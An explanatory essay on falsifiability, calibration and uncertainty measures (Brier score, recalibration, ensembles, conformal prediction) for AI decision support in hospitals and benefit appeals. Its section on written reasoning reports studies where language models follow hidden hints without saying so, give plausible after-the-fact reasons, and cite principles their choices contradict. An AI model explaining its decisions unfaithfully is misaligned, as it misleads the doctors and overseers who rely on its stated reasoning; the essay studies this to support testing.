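# Falsifiability and Transparent Uncertainty in AI Systems Used for High-Stakes Decisions

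## What epistemic standards ask of a system that informs decisions

A decision support system is software whose output a person or institution uses in making a decision, whether or not a person makes the final choice. Hospitals use such systems to spot patients who are getting worse, courts to estimate the chance that a defendant will reoffend, and benefits agencies to choose which claims to investigate. Some are predictive models, which turn data about a case into a number or label, and others are language models, which give advice in words. A high-stakes decision is one that can seriously affect someone's health, liberty, legal status, livelihood or safety. People who act on a system's output in such a decision need good reason to believe it, and epistemic standards define what counts as good reason.

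Suppose a screen on a hospital ward shows that a patient has a 20% risk of deteriorating. What would justify the doctor in relying on that number?

The doctor would first have to know what the 20% means. Such scores, called early warning scores, are common in hospitals. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six of them on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. They counted a patient as having deteriorated if, within 24 hours of a score, the patient died on the ward or moved straight from the ward to intensive care. Under that definition, 20% means that about one in five patients like this one will die or be moved to intensive care within 24 hours.

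Many displays are less clear. One of the six scores, a machine-learning model called eCART, runs from 0 to 100, and a busy reader could easily take it for a percentage. In the Yale data, deterioration followed readings of 97 or more only 23.3% of the time. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (2025), Churpek, Carey and colleagues, who built the score, reported 14.2% for the same readings across 21 hospitals. The two studies sampled patients and readings differently, so both figures can be right, but a doctor cannot work out either one from a score of 97 alone.

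### Falsifiability

The philosopher Karl Popper introduced the term "falsifiable" in the 1930s to separate the statements of empirical science from other kinds. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper (1983) wrote that a statement is falsifiable if and only if at least one possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a black swan in a Vienna park on a given morning would contradict it, even if no such swan was there. "All human actions are selfish" is not falsifiable, because its defender can find a hidden selfish motive behind any act of generosity. Neither is "there is a ceremony whose exact performance makes the devil appear", because after every failed attempt someone can reply that a detail of the ceremony was wrong. A warning that a patient "may deteriorate", with no time limit and no definition of deterioration, is also unfalsifiable, because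 it is compatible with whatever happens to the patient.

Falsifiability in this sense is purely a matter of logic and does not depend on whether anyone can carry out the test. "This patient will be in intensive care within 24 hours" is falsifiable even on a ward that keeps no record of transfers, although nobody there could find out how often such predictions fail. To test predictions in practice, someone has to record the outcomes, match them to the predictions and be free to publish the result. A developer can therefore meet Popper's criterion and still leave users with no means of checking the system.

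Popper also saw that a determined defender can always explain away evidence against a theory. Someone shown a black swan may answer that it cannot be a swan, since swans are white by nature. To prevent this, Popper asked anyone who proposes a theory as scientific to specify the conditions under which they would give it up. Applying the same request to a decision support system gives a working definition of falsifiability. A claim is falsifiable when the people who make it have said in advance which observations would count against it.

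Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, that a language model should be able to set out, on request, the evidence behind a conclusion, the weight it gave to conflicting evidence, and the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold. Only the last is Popper's request. The first two concern explanation, and they acknowledge that the reasoning current models write out can be a plausible story for an answer already fixed. A model could explain at length why a patient should stop taking a drug without making any claim that could turn out to be false. A hospital can test the 20% on the ward screen even though it comes with no explanation.

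Two old problems make the criterion hard to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces the first to the French physicist Pierre Duhem. A hypothesis yields a prediction only in combination with other assumptions, such as those about the instruments or the surrounding conditions. When the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but the failure does not show which. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to all knowledge, and held that a person can keep any belief by making large enough changes to their other beliefs.

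The standard illustration comes from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and rejected the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth should be and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they tried the same approach and postulated a planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein later explained the anomaly with a new theory of gravity, general relativity.

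Predictions on a hospital ward also depend on many supporting assumptions, though more mundane ones. eCART's most important variable is the patient's highest breathing rate over the previous day, and Churpek and colleagues found signs that one of the three health systems in their validation recorded breathing rates less often than the others. When a new value is missing, the software reuses an old one. The time of the outcome is also partly an assumption, because Edelson and colleagues took the moment of transfer to be the time of the last vital sign recorded on the ward. The developer can therefore blame the charting or the timestamps if a patient with a low score collapses, and can credit the treatment that the alert prompted if a patient with a high score stays well.

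Any of these excuses may be true. The appeal to Neptune was respectable because it could fail too. The new planet had to be in a particular part of the sky. A hospital can hold a developer to the same standard. If missing breathing rates are to blame, the errors should cluster among the patients whose rates are missing, which somebody can check.

Popper agreed that no experiment conclusively disproves a theory, but thought people exaggerated the importance of this. His example was Ernest Rutherford's gold-leaf experiment, in which about one alpha particle in twenty thousand bounced back from the foil. Under the prevailing model of the atom, this was logically possible but as incredible as an artillery shell rebounding from tissue paper, so Rutherford gave up the model.

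That example leads to the second difficulty, which is sharper for risk scores because their claims are probabilities. If a patient has a stated risk of 20%, neither deterioration nor recovery proves the score wrong. A longer run of cases doesn't solve the problem. If the score correctly gives 100 patients a 20% risk each, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that none of them deteriorates is 0.8^100, or about two in ten billion. Because that chance is not zero, a stubborn defender can always call the run a fluke within some longer series.

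The solution is for the parties to agree, before anyone sees the outcomes, how far the observed count may differ from the count implied by the stated risk before they reject the claim. They might agree to reject it if fewer than 12 or more than 28 of the 100 patients deteriorate, a rule that would wrongly reject a correct score about 3% of the time. The timing of the agreement matters more than the exact band, because once the results are in, the developer has an incentive to widen the band and a critic has an incentive to narrow it.

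### Calibration and the two kinds of uncertainty

Such a rule tests calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A score is well calibrated if the predicted event happens in about 20% of the cases scored at 20%, about 5% of those scored at 5%, and so on.

Calibration is distinct from discrimination, the ability to rank patients from lower to higher risk. If a calibrated model's risk estimates were all halved, the ranking would stay the same but every probability would be wrong. The ranking may be enough for a doctor choosing which of two patients gets the one free intensive care bed, but a doctor deciding whether a risk is high enough to justify a dangerous operation needs an accurate probability. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, called calibration the Achilles heel of predictive analytics. Yet evaluations of machine-learning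 models in medicine omit it more often than any other measure of performance, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores in cardiac surgery.

Good calibration in one place also doesn't guarantee good calibration in another. *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models* (2025) examined three models at 47 other children's hospitals. One model was adequately calibrated at three of those hospitals, and the other two were adequately calibrated at nine each.

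A doctor may learn very little about an individual patient from a risk score, even if the score is perfectly calibrated. For example, software that gave every patient the ward's average risk would be well calibrated, but it wouldn't help the doctor identify which patients are at higher risk. Separating two kinds of uncertainty helps show what calibration leaves out.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world. Two patients may have identical readings, yet only one develops a blood clot in the lungs overnight. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that more data or a better model could reduce. For example, a model trained on very few pregnant patients gives an unreliable estimate for the next one. A risk estimate of 20% can reflect either kind of uncertainty, since it may be based on thousands of similar patients, a fifth of whom deteriorated, or it may be little better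 than a guess.

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how large the epistemic part can be. They estimated the risk of cancer for each of 100 patients with ovarian tumours at a hospital in Leuven, using 59,400 models. All the models used the same six facts about the patient, such as age and tumour size. They differed in the random sample of training patients, the statistical method, how the modellers defined measurements and filled gaps in the data, and whether the training data came from Leuven, Rome or Malmö.

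When only the random sample varied, and each sample held 10,000 synthetic patients, the central 95% of the estimates for a given patient spanned 4 percentage points on average. When everything varied, they spanned 39 points on average, and 99 points for one patient. On average, 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about whether a patient's risk was above the usual threshold for surgery. Yet the models did well when judged on the whole group. Given one patient with cancer and one without, they gave the higher risk to the patient with cancer about 92% of the time.

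The spread may overstate the difficulty a doctor in Leuven faces, because that doctor would be unlikely to choose a model trained in Malmö. On the other hand, the researchers held the six predictors fixed, and a different choice of predictors would have added to the spread. That choice matters because of what philosophers call the reference class problem. A patient's "individual" risk is the rate of the event among people who share certain recorded features. Adding a feature puts the same patient in a different group with a different rate, and no fact about the patient determines which group is the right one.

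A model can improve results across a whole population even when its estimates for single patients are unstable, and Barreñada and colleagues think that benefit is enough to justify using it. They conclude that it should inform decisions but not dictate them. This seems right, but it depends heavily on what the display shows. A doctor who sees only "20%" cannot know that an equally good model might have shown 8% or 35%.

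### Warrant and authority

Few doctors will examine any of this. They will rely on the score because the hospital bought it, because a regulator cleared it, or because it appears in the patient's record next to the blood results. They will be relying on authority, which is the standing of whoever asserts a claim, rather than on what philosophers call warrant, the evidence and reasoning that entitle someone to assert it.

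In the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, the most widely available machine-learning score was the Epic Deterioration Index, which had not been formally vetted. It did worse than the National Early Warning Score, a simple tally that staff can work out without a computer. At matched high-risk thresholds, deterioration followed 14.5% of the Epic index's alarms and 19.1% of the simple score's. eCART came first, and the study's affiliations include AgileMD, the company that markets it. That is a reason for some caution about eCART's result, but it matters less for the comparison between the other two scores.

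Trusting a system only because of its standing can do terrible damage, as it did when British courts convicted sub-postmasters on the strength of shortfalls shown in the Post Office's Horizon accounting software. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) explains why people should still sometimes take a system's output on authority.

The philosopher Hardwig argued that a layperson can rationally believe something without having their own evidence for it, because they can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. This can hold even if the layperson wouldn't understand the expert's evidence. Each of us believes far more than we could ever check, since we lack the time, often the training, and sometimes the ability. If all those unchecked beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, which is absurd. Someone who relied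 only on their own reasoning would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

Experts also have to rely on the word of others. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. Collecting the data alone took about 50 person-years. No single person could have done the experiment, so either nobody knows its result or people can know things on the word of others.

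The argument holds only if the chain of trust ends with someone who has the actual evidence, because a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert add nothing to the case for the expert's claim. For example, a doctor trusts the hospital's purchasing committee, which trusts the regulator, which trusts the developer's validation study. The doctor's reliance is reasonable if the study is sound, even if the doctor has never heard of it. But if each party relies on the reputation of the next and nobody has counted outcomes, the output is unjustified, however eminent the parties are.

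Hardwig said less about how the doctor would know which of these chains was in place. He allowed laypeople to refuse to defer when they have grounds to think that an expert is biased, lying, covering for colleagues or giving in to pressure. He added that such suspicions matter more to outsiders than to fellow experts, who can test the arguments directly. Otherwise, he thought, a layperson may raise objections but must let the expert decide whether they are any good. Willard (1990), in *Authority*, accepted that deferring to experts is presumptively rational, and he didn't think that requiring individuals to master complex fields themselves was a solution. But he pointed out that deference tends to close off debate. This does the most harm when the expert on a system is the company that sells it.

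Falsifiable claims offer a partial remedy, and the realistic aim is authority that outsiders can check. A doctor who could never follow how a model with 97 variables works can still understand a count of how many patients with high scores went on to intensive care. The doctor still has to trust whoever did the counting, but that need not be the developer, and a second hospital can repeat the count.

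Epistemic standards place three requirements on decision support systems. The people who build and deploy a system should make claims that could be shown to be false, and they should show how uncertain its outputs are. No single authority, whether a developer, an institution or a government, should be able to settle the answer just by asserting it.

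## Turning an AI output into a claim that can be proved wrong

To test a 20% prediction shown on its ward screen, a hospital must say what event is predicted, for whom and by when, or make the developer do so.

Suppose the hospital takes its outcome and its 24-hour window from Edelson and colleagues. It then specifies which patients the claim covers, for example adults on general wards. It should count each patient once, at the first reading of 20%, because someone who stays at 20% all night would otherwise be counted many times. The hospital and the developer then agree on what result would count as failure.

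The claim might be that, of the next 1,000 adults on the general wards whom version 5 of the score puts at 20% risk, between 175 and 225 will die on the ward or go straight to intensive care within 24 hours. The hospital dates the claim and files it with someone outside the company before anyone knows the outcomes.

The band assumes that the score is right and the cases are independent. The expected number of events is then 1,000 × 0.2 = 200. The standard deviation, which measures how far chance typically moves the count from 200, is the square root of 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 12.6. Under these assumptions, the count would fall outside the band about 4% of the time. A count of 260 would be 4.7 standard deviations too high, and a count at least that high would occur by chance less than once in 300,000 tries. The hospital could reasonably conclude that the score understates the risk.

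A test on a small sample is much less likely to detect a wrong risk estimate. If the true risk is 26%, the test on 1,000 patients will detect the error more than 99% of the time, but the test on 100 patients described earlier, with its band of 12 to 28, will detect it only a little more than a quarter of the time.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. A flu outbreak can raise the risk of everyone on a ward in the same week. If the outcomes of every pair of patients had a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation would rise from 12.6 to about 42, and 260 events would be unremarkable. The hospital can reduce this correlation by spreading the sample over many wards and months, and the parties should agree in advance on any allowance for what remains. The test also requires that no outcomes are missing and that treatment prompted by an alarm doesn't distort them.

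### The Brier score

The band tests a single stated probability, but most systems assign different probabilities to different patients. The Brier score measures error across all of them. It is the average squared difference between each patient's stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose two of ten patients deteriorate. One system gave all ten a 20% risk, so its score is (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.16. Another gave 60% to three patients, including the two who deteriorated, and 5% to the other seven, so its score is (2 × 0.4² + 0.6² + 7 × 0.05²) / 10, or about 0.07. Both systems appear well calibrated, as far as ten patients can show, but the second does better because it separates higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

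The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best average score by stating the probability they believe. Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, a forecasting tournament website, gives the example of a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they put on the outcome that happened. Someone asked whether a fair die will land on six would score 0.72 on average with the honest answer, 17%, but 0.80 by saying 5%, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

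Exaggerating a probability raises the average Brier score, which means a worse result. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the average score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q. The manual for the scoringutils software package confirms this with a million simulated events that each had a 70% chance. Stating a figure 15 points too high or too low made the score worse by about 0.0225, which is 0.15². A developer who overstates risks for fear of missing a death therefore receives the same penalty as one who understates them by the same amount to avoid false alarms.

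The Brier score penalizes extreme confidence fairly lightly. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it 99% scores 0.98 and one who gave it 99.9% scores 0.998. Metaculus uses the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. With this score, the same two forecasts get −4.6 and −6.9. A hospital that is mainly worried about false reassurance may prefer the log score.

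Accuracy scores mean little on their own. If an outcome strikes one patient in a hundred, software that tells everyone "1%" gets a Brier score of about 0.01 without distinguishing any patient from any other. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* makes the same point about hit rates, since even 100% is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. Scores are useful for comparing systems on the same cases.

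### How a system escapes refutation

A developer whose score fails the test can still claim success, most easily by redefining the outcome. If too few high-risk patients reach intensive care, the developer can also count calls to the emergency team, which will make the score look better. The hospital should keep reporting results under the original definition alongside any new one. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), a public collection of forecasts by people and AI systems, lets readers see which questions changed after the forecasts were made.

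Replacing the model has a similar effect. Companies often have good reasons to update their software, but after each update they can dismiss bad results as belonging to the old version. A company that updated its score every 100 patients might never collect enough results on any one version to reveal the six-point error above. The hospital should tie each claim to a version number and treat a new version as untested until it has its own results. Running the new version on past patients' data helps, although the developer may have tuned it to those patients' outcomes.

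Vague wording can make a prediction hard to settle, even when the forecaster wants it tested. In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted that AI systems would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer the prediction seemed to have clearly failed, but the result was more ambiguous than the forecaster had assumed. A hospital can catch such problems early by inventing a few awkward outcomes and asking two people to judge separately how the wording applies to each.

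The last way a developer can avoid being proved wrong is to blame the user. If staff ignore an alarm and the patient dies, whether the system failed depends on what the developer claimed. A claim that 20% of such patients deteriorate does not cover how staff will respond. But if the developer claimed that the system reduces deaths, that claim was about the software as used by busy nurses, and alarms they learn to ignore are evidence against it.

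### Falsifiability pipelines and written reasoning

Language models often give advice and reasons without a probability. For these systems, Marchal and colleagues propose "falsifiability pipelines", in which people scrutinise and correct a model's inferences much as reviewers do with an expert's work. Besides the weights and conditions mentioned earlier, the model would supply an audit trail showing what evidence it relied on, how it vetted that evidence and which tools it used.

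If a model advises a doctor to stop a patient's blood thinner, its audit trail would list the notes and guidelines it used and record how heavily it weighed a recent bleed against the risk of a stroke. The trail might also specify that the advice no longer holds if a scan shows a clot.

The proposal depends on the model describing its own reasoning accurately, which researchers call being "faithful". Researchers often test this by planting a hint to the answer in the question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that models frequently follow the hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. It also notes that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test in which three reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, were substantially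 more faithful than models without this training.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested the audit trail more directly. They gave six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and asked each model to name the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. The answer changed only 23.3% of the time. It changed less often when the original answer was correct (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%).

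Bolla and colleagues may be right to suspect that the models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and add plausible reasons afterwards, but their test cannot establish this. A clear case often contains several clues pointing to the same diagnosis, so a good doctor wouldn't change the answer either if one were removed. Some of the changes may also be noise, because answers changed most on the questions where the models were already inconsistent from one attempt to the next. *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), which describes a similar test on 100 exam questions, addresses part of this problem by comparing deletions that make a right answer wrong with deletions that make a wrong answer right.

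In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) examined whether models can report how much weight they give each factor in a decision. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose as 100 invented characters would, each with random preferences about one kind of purchase. One character, for example, chose between flats that differed in ceiling height, floor area and three other features. The training data showed the choices but never the preferences behind them. The researchers then used new choices to infer how much weight the models gave each feature, and asked the models to report those weights.

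The weights that the two models reported correlated with their actual weights at 0.54 and 0.50. The correlations were close to zero for versions without the training, so the models were not just guessing what most buyers want. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to about 0.75. This suggests that developers could train models to report their weights more accurately, although weighing five listed features of a flat is much simpler than weighing the risk of a bleed against the risk of a stroke.

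Models did worse at stating what would change their answers. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, had seven models predict heart disease from a person's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. They collected each model's answer for all 1,936 combinations, so they knew where its prediction switched. When asked for any change that would switch the prediction, the models usually gave one that worked, but it was often far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest such change, they usually gave one too small to switch it. On a similar task about income, the share of suggested changes that worked fell from 97% for the first request to 36% for the second. Across all the tasks, the models found the exact smallest change 14.9% of the time.

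A model's explanation might state that it would have predicted low risk at a blood pressure of 110, when in fact it still predicts high risk at that value. A doctor can discover this error by entering 110. But the explanation concerns when the model would change its prediction, whereas Popper asked when the prediction would be false. An explanation could correctly identify the blood pressure that would change the prediction, and the prediction could still be wrong about the patient's heart.

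The most encouraging results come from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a model's explanation of its decision in one case helps an observer predict its answer to a similar one. Five other language models acted as observers. They saw a case, the first model's answer and a second, slightly different case, and guessed how the first model would answer the second case, both with and without its explanation. The study covered 7,000 pairs of cases and 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

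They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered. For example, if observers guessed right 80% of the time without an explanation and 84% with one, the explanation delivered 4 of the 20 possible percentage points, or 20%. The actual figures ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers guessed wrong.

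Explanations from these models, which are all older than the best now available, therefore contain real information but are not reliable enough to use as an audit trail without checking. A hospital can treat them as predictions about the model's behaviour and test them by changing the inputs. Marchal and colleagues suggest that where AI systems come to know more than human experts, people should judge the systems' reasoning by qualities such as plausibility, testability and consistency. Given the experiments above, plausibility seems the weakest of these criteria.

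### Forecasting tournaments as a working case

Metaculus already holds AI systems to most of the rules above. It writes down how each question will be settled, records the probabilities before the answer is known, and scores them afterwards. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the ten best AI forecasters, or bots, did against ten professional human forecasters.

The comparison uses differences in log score, multiplied by 100, so zero means the teams did equally well. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The bot team scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −8.9 in the fourth, and −17.7 and −20.0 in the first two quarters of 2025. It scored −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer.

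The summer gap is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), though that doesn't prove the two teams are equally good. The result also depends on which bots the team includes. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Anyone who says AI forecasters have caught up with professionals needs to specify the population, just as the hospital does.

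Other organisations disagree about how far the result extends. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports on the institute's own benchmark, which compares AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that parity and notes that Metaculus uses short-term questions, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, and the "large margin" it cites for the professionals on Metaculus had disappeared by the 2026 seasons. Its point about short-term questions still stands, and could be tested with longer-term ones.

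### Advice in prose and value judgements

Suppose a language model tells a woman who has lost her disability benefit that she has "a strong case" and should appeal. "A strong case" is too vague to test, but it can be restated as a forecast, such as a 70% chance that a tribunal restores the benefit within six months. Her result alone would be weak evidence of the forecast's accuracy, but an advice charity could collect hundreds of these forecasts and calculate their Brier score.

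The recommendation to appeal is harder to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the woman had done the opposite. The charity would have to compare similar claimants who did and didn't receive the advice, ideally choosing at random who received it. If her problem is very unusual, there may be no similar claimants. Research on written reasoning has not covered this kind of advice. The closest clinical test identified in the review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used only multiple-choice questions.

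No outcome can refute a value judgement, but an experiment can show that a model doesn't follow the principle it cites. In the 2026 experiments by Mayne and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the vehicle continue, and its stated reason was that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. This refutes the model's explanation but doesn't show whether the principle was a good one.

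Using a risk score involves value judgements too. A hospital that sends for the emergency team at 20% instead of 10% accepts more missed emergencies in return for fewer false alarms. A calibrated score can help the hospital estimate how many of each to expect, but the hospital still has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to save one life. Marchal and colleagues want models to distinguish established fact, inference, opinion and speculation, which they say current models frequently confuse. If a model's output describes a patient's risk of bleeding as too high to continue a drug, it should give the risk separately, so that the hospital can check the number and the patient can decide whether it is too high.

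## Measuring how uncertain a system is

A hospital that asks for a patient's risk of bleeding as a separate number also needs to know how the software calculates it. Many systems do not produce a usable probability directly. A classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, gives each category a raw score, and a higher score means only that the model ranks that category higher. Recalibration converts raw scores into probabilities that match observed frequencies.

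The simplest method is a lookup table. The developer groups past patients by raw score, calculates the share of each group that deteriorated, and displays that share for future patients in the group. At Yale, an eCART score of 97 or more would be displayed as 23%.

Platt scaling fits a smooth curve instead. It turns a raw score z into the probability 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b)), and the developer chooses a and b to fit the outcomes of patients whose data wasn't used to train the model. When there are several possible diagnoses, developers often use temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same number T before converting the scores to probabilities. If three diagnoses have raw scores of 4, 2 and 0, the usual conversion gives them probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. With T = 2 they get 67%, 24% and 9%, which keeps the diagnoses in the same order but makes the prediction less confident.

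### Calibration error

Researchers usually check the result with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and find the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed frequency in bin b − average stated probability in bin b|

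Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N is the total.

Averaging within a bin can hide large errors. Suppose a system gives 100 patients a risk of 22%, and 38 of them deteriorate. It gives another 100 patients a risk of 38%, and 22 of them deteriorate. In a bin from 20% to 40%, the average stated risk and the observed frequency are both 30%, so the ECE is zero, even though the system gave the higher risk to the group that deteriorated less often. With bins ten points wide, the ECE is 16 points. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that binning makes a model look better calibrated than it is, and concludes that Platt scaling and temperature scaling work less well than published figures suggest.

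Narrower bins contain fewer patients, so the observed frequency in each is less reliable. If a perfectly calibrated system gives ten patients a 20% risk, the observed frequency will differ from 20% by nearly 10 points on average. Language models make binning harder because they favour a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that most of the confidence levels they stated were one of two or three values, such as 95 and 100. Switching from ten bins to twenty changed GPT-5.2's ECE on a general-knowledge test by up to about 13% of its value.

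The number of bins doesn't always matter. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), a study of software that labels every pixel in an image, ranked recalibration methods in the same order with 20 bins as with 50. Giving each bin the same number of cases also reduces the bias, according to *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025). For risk-averse users, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. But no average over a bin will reveal a single wildly wrong prediction, and *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that one such error can matter a great deal when predicting whether a patient has a disease. A developer should at least publish the full table of bins, with the number of patients in each, alongside the Brier score, which needs no bins.

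### Ensembles

A recalibrated 20% is still a single number, and the study of ovarian tumours in Leuven showed that equally good models can give the same patient very different risk estimates. An ensemble reveals some of this disagreement. The developer trains several models separately, often from different random starting points or on different samples of the data, and compares their predictions.

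For a yes-or-no outcome, let p_m be the risk according to model m, and let P be the average across the models. Then:

P(1 − P) = average of p_m(1 − p_m) + variance of p_m

The left side is the total uncertainty about the outcome. Researchers usually treat the first term on the right as aleatoric uncertainty and the second, which measures disagreement between the models, as epistemic. If five models all give the outcome a 20% chance, the total is 0.16 and the disagreement is zero. If they give 5%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 50%, the average and the total stay the same, but disagreement makes up about a fifth of the total.

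Disagreement among models reveals only the uncertainty that comes from what the developer varied between them. In Leuven, an ensemble whose models differed only in their random training samples would have missed most of the disagreement, which appeared only when the method, the definitions and the data source also varied.

Wide disagreement among models is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but agreement is only a weak reason to trust it, because models also agree when they share a mistake. If a hospital's records leave out the blood thinners that patients take at home, every model trained on those records will ignore those drugs, and the models' agreement will be no evidence that the omission is harmless.

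### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers with a guarantee about coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. It does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works with any model, even an inaccurate one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) sets out the method and its proofs.

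Suppose a hospital has software that gives a probability to each possible cause of a patient's breathlessness. The hospital wants sets that contain the true cause 90% of the time. It would do the following:

1. Set aside 99 past patients whose true diagnosis it knows and on whom the model did not train.
2. Score the model's error on each patient as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true diagnosis.
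3. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the cut-off.
4. For a new patient, calculate the same score for every possible diagnosis, and return each diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the 90th score is 0.85, the set will contain every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 15%. For a new patient, the model might give 55% to a clot in the lungs, 30% to pneumonia, 10% to heart failure and 5% to asthma. The doctor would then see "clot or pneumonia".

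In general, with n calibration cases and an error rate of α, the cut-off is the kth smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here that is 0.9 × 100 = 90. The formula uses n + 1 because the new patient is the hundredth case. If nothing sets this patient apart from the other 99, the score of their true diagnosis is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. It has a 90 in 100 chance of being among the 90 smallest, and whenever it is, the set contains the true diagnosis. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage, so the guarantee is:

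P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α

The argument assumes nothing about the model's quality, so a poor model still gets 90% coverage, but its sets will be larger. With eight or fewer calibration cases, the hospital could guarantee 90% coverage only by listing every possible diagnosis.

The same method gives ranges for quantities. The score is then the distance between the predicted and true values. If the 90th smallest distance is 8 units, the display shows the prediction plus or minus 8. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) applies the method to radiotherapy planning.

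The assumption that nothing sets the new patient apart is called exchangeability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that data are exchangeable if reordering the cases, including the new one, would leave their joint distribution the same. Independent draws from a single population meet this condition.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn, and each hospital draws only one. If the cases are independent, the long-run coverage of a hospital with 99 calibration patients has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. About 6% of such hospitals would cover less than 85% of cases. With 999 calibration patients, the standard deviation falls to about 1 percentage point.

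### Why coverage can fail for a group or a person

Averaging over patients creates a more serious problem. Suppose the sets contain the true diagnosis for 95% of people in a group that makes up nine tenths of the hospital's patients, but for only 45% of the rest. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. The guarantee holds, yet the sets miss the true diagnosis for more than half of the smaller group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme example, in which a doctor's predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but never for those under 25.

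Without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for each patient, given everything on that patient's record. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for measurements that vary continuously, so that no past patient has exactly the same reading as the new one. To see why, we can imagine a population identical to the real one, except that one patient in a billion has exactly the new patient's reading and a bizarre outcome. The hospital's data would almost certainly look the same in either population. For the guarantee to hold in the imaginary population, the method would have to include the bizarre outcome in its prediction at least 90% of the time. Because the data look the same, it would have to include that outcome just as often in the real population. The same reasoning applies to every other possible outcome, so for a numerical prediction the average width of the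 range is infinite.

Barber and colleagues examined the weaker goal of 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A hospital can achieve this by using ranges with 99.5% coverage across all patients. Even if the 0.5% of patients whose ranges are wrong all fell in one such subgroup, they would make up at most 5% of it. These ranges would usually be very wide, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better without further assumptions.

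A hospital can do better by choosing the groups that matter in advance and setting a separate cut-off for each. If it chooses age bands, for example, the guarantee holds within each band. But every group needs enough calibration patients of its own, and few hospitals have 99 past patients who are young, pregnant and diabetic. Groups that nobody listed also get no guarantee of their own.

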